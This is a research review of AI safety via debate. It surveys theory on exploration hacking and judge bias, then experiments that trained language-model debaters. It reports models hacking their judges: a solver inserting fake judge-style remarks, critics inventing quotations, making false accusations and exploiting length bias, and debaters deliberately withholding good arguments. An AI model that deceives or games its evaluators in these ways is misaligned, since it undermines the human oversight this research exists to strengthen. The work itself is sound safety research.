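Reinforcement learning can strengthen only strategies that a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model fails to try strategies that would earn reward. A debater might, for instance, never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues guess that exploration hacking is the main way training could settle somewhere other than a global equilibrium, but they call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.

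Zero-sum rewards help somewhat, because if both debaters avoid an argument that would expose one of them, the other is giving up reward. A developer would therefore only need to show that neither model could gain much more reward, without having to define or detect bad intentions. Buhl and colleagues call such evidence an exploration guarantee, and they concede that nobody knows how to get a robust one. Their ideas include training a separate model to predict how much further exploration would gain, and sampling many attempts from a trusted model to see what a debater should be able to find.

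Another proposal is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward does not fall much, that is evidence she was not exploration hacking. The same experiment helps with the accuracy bound above, because α is at least as large as the fall in her reward. If her reward drops from 0.0150 to 0.0100, for example, Bob was at least 0.005 short of his best response, and the original reward guaranteed at most 64% accuracy, not 94%.

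Finding no change is less informative. Bob may be stuck, or he may be avoiding the same arguments as Alice, especially if both run on the same weights. Starting him from a different model would make the test more convincing.

### When the equilibrium itself is dishonest

Even perfect training would not remove systematic judge error. Theorem 6.2 defines the "correct" answer as the one that follows from the human judge's verdicts, so if the judge is biased, the theorem guarantees agreement with the biased answer.

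Suppose judges reliably accept drug trials with a worthless control group, as long as the group is large. An honest Bob who gives such a trial a probability of 0 loses one point when the judge accepts it, which is 64 times the honest prover's minimum reward with ρ = 2. Further training teaches him to predict the verdict instead of the truth, and the debaters end up sharing the judge's mistake. Training Bob further can therefore help show why Alice lies. It should lower her reward if she lies because Bob is undertrained, but not if she lies because the judge is biased, since Bob then has no winning reply. Better exploration doesn't fix the judge's bias either, and may lead the debaters to new errors to exploit.

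Random mistakes by the judge should average out over many debates, as Buhl and colleagues point out. Systematic mistakes don't average out, and nobody knows how low their rate has to be. An average rate can be misleading because Alice chooses the argument. With four subclaims at each of five levels, a full argument ends in 1,024 final claims. If the judge is systematically wrong about 1% of them, about ten are exploitable, and Alice can look for arguments that rely on these. Stable arguments offer some protection because a few wrong verdicts shouldn't overturn them, but a bias that affects many similar claims at once could still do so.

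According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that dishonest debaters could win recursive debates by exploiting judges' systematic errors, which they call judge hacking. They want judges to be robust on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not just on average.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, raises a related objection to training a model on its own verdicts. Such training assumes that when a model is shown an answer, its verdict tracks whether the answer is right. Zhou argues that this assumption fails structurally, so self-play rewards the more convincing answer. The usual reply is that debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing a convincing mistake. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton et al., 2026) supports this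 reply for mathematics tasks with an AI judge. But the opponent can help only where the judge can recognise a good rebuttal.

Carro and colleagues found that the effect of debate on accuracy varies widely between judges. They had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing a single adviser did not help them. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The debaters were not trained to persuade these particular judges, so the results don't show how the judges would fare against debaters optimised to exploit them.

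Voudouris and colleagues suggest that diverse juries might reduce judge hacking. If three judges each err 20% of the time, a majority vote errs about 10% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 20% when a shared bias makes them all err on the same questions. Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven AI judges, some of which they had prompted to hold false beliefs. When all seven ran on the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and switched to one 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The diverse panels mixed both models and personas, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

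Buhl and colleagues propose changing the debate as well as the judge, for example by letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased. They also describe a way to mislead even a judge who makes no mistakes. Alice can use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the argument is invalid. A judge who sees only the final claim would not notice. Cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano used against ambiguous phrases, catches this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.

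## What has happened when language models were trained to debate?

Most debate experiments have tested whether a judge picks the right answer more often after a debate, without training the debaters. These experiments can't show how debaters would behave after training.

The early experiments took place at New York University and used questions about long stories. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate. When Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it, debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models as debaters. On tasks with no hidden text, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation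 as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate's advantage over consultancy appeared when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Recent results depend heavily on which models are used. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve coding and logic problems and another, the critic, agree or disagree with its answers. With mathematics added in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the critic raised judges' accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points over consultancy in five of eight pairings and made no clear difference in the other three. It helped most where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges gained 16 points, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from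 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debates.

Julian Michael said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that such studies make the supervisor more accurate, but the aim is to make the trained model more accurate.

### A first gain from training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear benefit from training models to debate. An earlier attempt by Radhakrishnan (2023) had not made judges significantly more accurate.

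The researchers used the hidden-story task and a small model, Llama 3 8B. One copy defended the correct answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on human verdicts so that its confidence would match its accuracy. At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers played the debate out from both and trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. They ran this process twice.

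The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before this training, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge was no more accurate with them. The debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had before. Its success carried over to a different judge, GPT-4o, much better than the consultants' did, which suggests it had not simply learned the first judge's weaknesses.

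Refutation, which the 2018 argument for debate relies on, added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over the versions tested, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with a single consultant. When it read two opposing consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time. Debates with one speech per side, which leave no room for replies, worked as well as debates with two.

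The failure here is a lack of capability. Either the debaters could not refute each other well, or the judge could not use their refutations. Arnesen and colleagues saw signs that more training would help further, so their debaters were probably still some way from an equilibrium. The experiment can't show whether debate teaches a model to choose honest answers, because the researchers assigned the answers.

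### Training a model to choose its own answers

The experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is closer to the original proposal. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal, so judge hacking is one form of it.

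A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The judge never changed during training. The researchers had the true answers but used them as a reward only in a separate comparison run.

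| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stays roughly level |
| True answers | 77.3% | Stays roughly level |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain at the peak is only 2 points and comes from four runs with debate, three without a critic and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

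They care more about what happened after the peak, because a developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert remarks written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such remarks. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob, Alice did not develop these habits, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

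The researchers also tried instructing Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one merely told to.

### How settled was the play?

The win rate between two debaters can stay steady while both improve at the same speed, so Kenton and colleagues matched each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Bob improved for roughly the first 25% of training and Alice for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither gained consistently on the other, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

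This is encouraging evidence on convergence, but the versions compared were only 5% of training apart. The worry from 2018 was that debaters would forget how to answer old lies. A test for that would match an Alice from the end of training against a Bob from near the beginning, and a Bob from the end against an Alice from near the beginning.

Play may also have settled at a local equilibrium rather than a global one. The DeepMind team ran an experiment that resembles the proposed test of freezing Alice and training Bob further, though for a different purpose. They froze an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash as Alice and trained Bob using the true answers. When they rewarded Bob for giving correct verdicts himself, he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the right verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob could therefore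 learn to recognise errors that he struggled to convince the judge of, perhaps because the judge was noisy or hard to persuade. This is a limit on capability rather than obfuscation. The experiment doesn't measure how much a trained Bob could still gain against a trained Alice.

Exploration hacking could also keep debaters from finding better strategies. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that debaters improved more slowly during training on topics where the researchers had set them to underperform, especially in longer debates.

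The DeepMind setup differed from the one in the theorems. It used one critique and no recursion, and it gave Alice and Bob equal shares of each training batch, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend extra updates for Bob. The DeepMind team kept training stable by restricting Bob and by cutting the learning rate to a quarter of what they used without a critic.

### What the critic learned

The restriction limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without this limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Alice's accuracy collapsed, according to the team's blog post about the paper.

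Training found a better strategy for Bob, which was to hack the judge, so non-convergence doesn't explain this failure. The later runs had a word limit, and any equilibrium they reached is an equilibrium of the game with that limit. Without it, more training would probably have made things worse. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome with current models unless developers restrict the players. A drawback of the word limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

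Some of this behaviour continued under the limit. One version of Bob's instructions told him to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. He often confirmed them early in training but rarely did later, since he got no reward for agreeing. He correctly pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

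The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solution and to claim falsely that she had misread the question. Allowing Alice a rebuttal restored her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge, even though she too began using capital letters and making accusations. A rebuttal had made no difference with the stronger judge.

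The blog post compares Bob to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. It accepts that Bob may lie, because users would see only Alice's first answer. This aim is weaker than the honesty on both sides that Irving and colleagues hoped for, and the later theorems guarantee nothing stronger. But Bob's lies do harm when they reduce Alice's reward for correct answers, as they did in the runs without a word limit.

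People are swayed by similar tactics. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. These devices moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study was too small to show an effect for any single device. The researchers had also kept only debates in which the device moved at least one of six AI models towards the side using it and moved none away, so the average doesn't apply to rhetoric in general. Training a debater would similarly select for tactics that work. But its opponent could use them too, and the experiment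 didn't test debates in which both sides did.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver's accuracy rose in the experiment by Wells and colleagues too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable as training went on.

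The solver's accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse. For example, the critic's tricks might lead the judge to reject 90% of wrong answers and 70% of correct ones. The judge would then be mistaken about most correct answers, but a correct answer would still earn three times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the solver would still gain by being right. That incentive disappears if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything.

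Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could solve before training. The judge could also already recognise most correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In the DeepMind experiment, both roles still had a lot of mathematics to learn. A critic with little left to learn about finding errors can improve mainly by becoming more persuasive.

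The harder problems could plausibly explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models and training methods. DeepMind's critic dominated the debates until the team limited its word count, so the word limits may account for as much of the difference as the harder problems do. Separating the two effects would require varying problem difficulty and word limits independently.

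### Does the critic need training?

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection instead in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026). In this method, a model writes N responses and keeps the one that scores highest. Like training, this favours responses that win, but it doesn't change the model.

For each of 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. By selecting among these outputs, the researchers could vary how strongly each side was optimized to win. Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming questions, an example of judge hacking by the solver. Adding a critic largely removed the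 problem. Selecting the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference to accuracy.

If that holds in real training, the benefit of debate may come mostly from having a competent critic rather than from approaching equilibrium. The DeepMind team concluded the opposite. In their preliminary runs, critics that did not learn were no better than no critic, and they consider it essential to train Bob alongside Alice.

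The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia's main comparisons selected the best of only ten responses, whereas reinforcement learning can build up a strategy that the original model would almost never have produced. A solver that trains for long enough may learn to beat a fixed critic, and only then would the critic need to improve. Arcadia raises this possibility and says its results don't settle the question. The method also couldn't reveal tricks that work on every question, because it selects responses separately for each one. The study provides no evidence about convergence, because no model learned anything in it.

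### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate, the protocol with the strongest guarantees, on questions about long stories. They report in their abstract that the models converged to degenerate strategies, which exploited the estimator or left the debate uninformative. But their measurements suggest that the models barely learned.

The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The KL divergence, which measures how far the prover's outputs had drifted from the original model's, stayed almost flat. Guan and Hou write that a prover frozen at the start would probably have behaved much the same. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although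 it could read the story.

The test was also very short. The main runs trained a 1-billion-parameter model for at most 100 iterations, with one chance to update the prover every five iterations, or at most 20 in total. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for 120 iterations over four days, which would have allowed 24 updates at the same rate. The estimator learned from labels produced by other AI models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The debates were shallow, and none tested obfuscated arguments.

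The models failed to converge, most likely because they weren't capable enough, as the prover often could not write relevant subclaims. The results are weak evidence about whether a more capable pair could learn to play well, and they don't show that the equilibrium is dishonest. Guan and Hou propose first collecting a set of coherent subclaims and training the estimator on them alone until its probabilities are reliable. They would then train both models together again, and address obfuscated arguments only once that training was stable.
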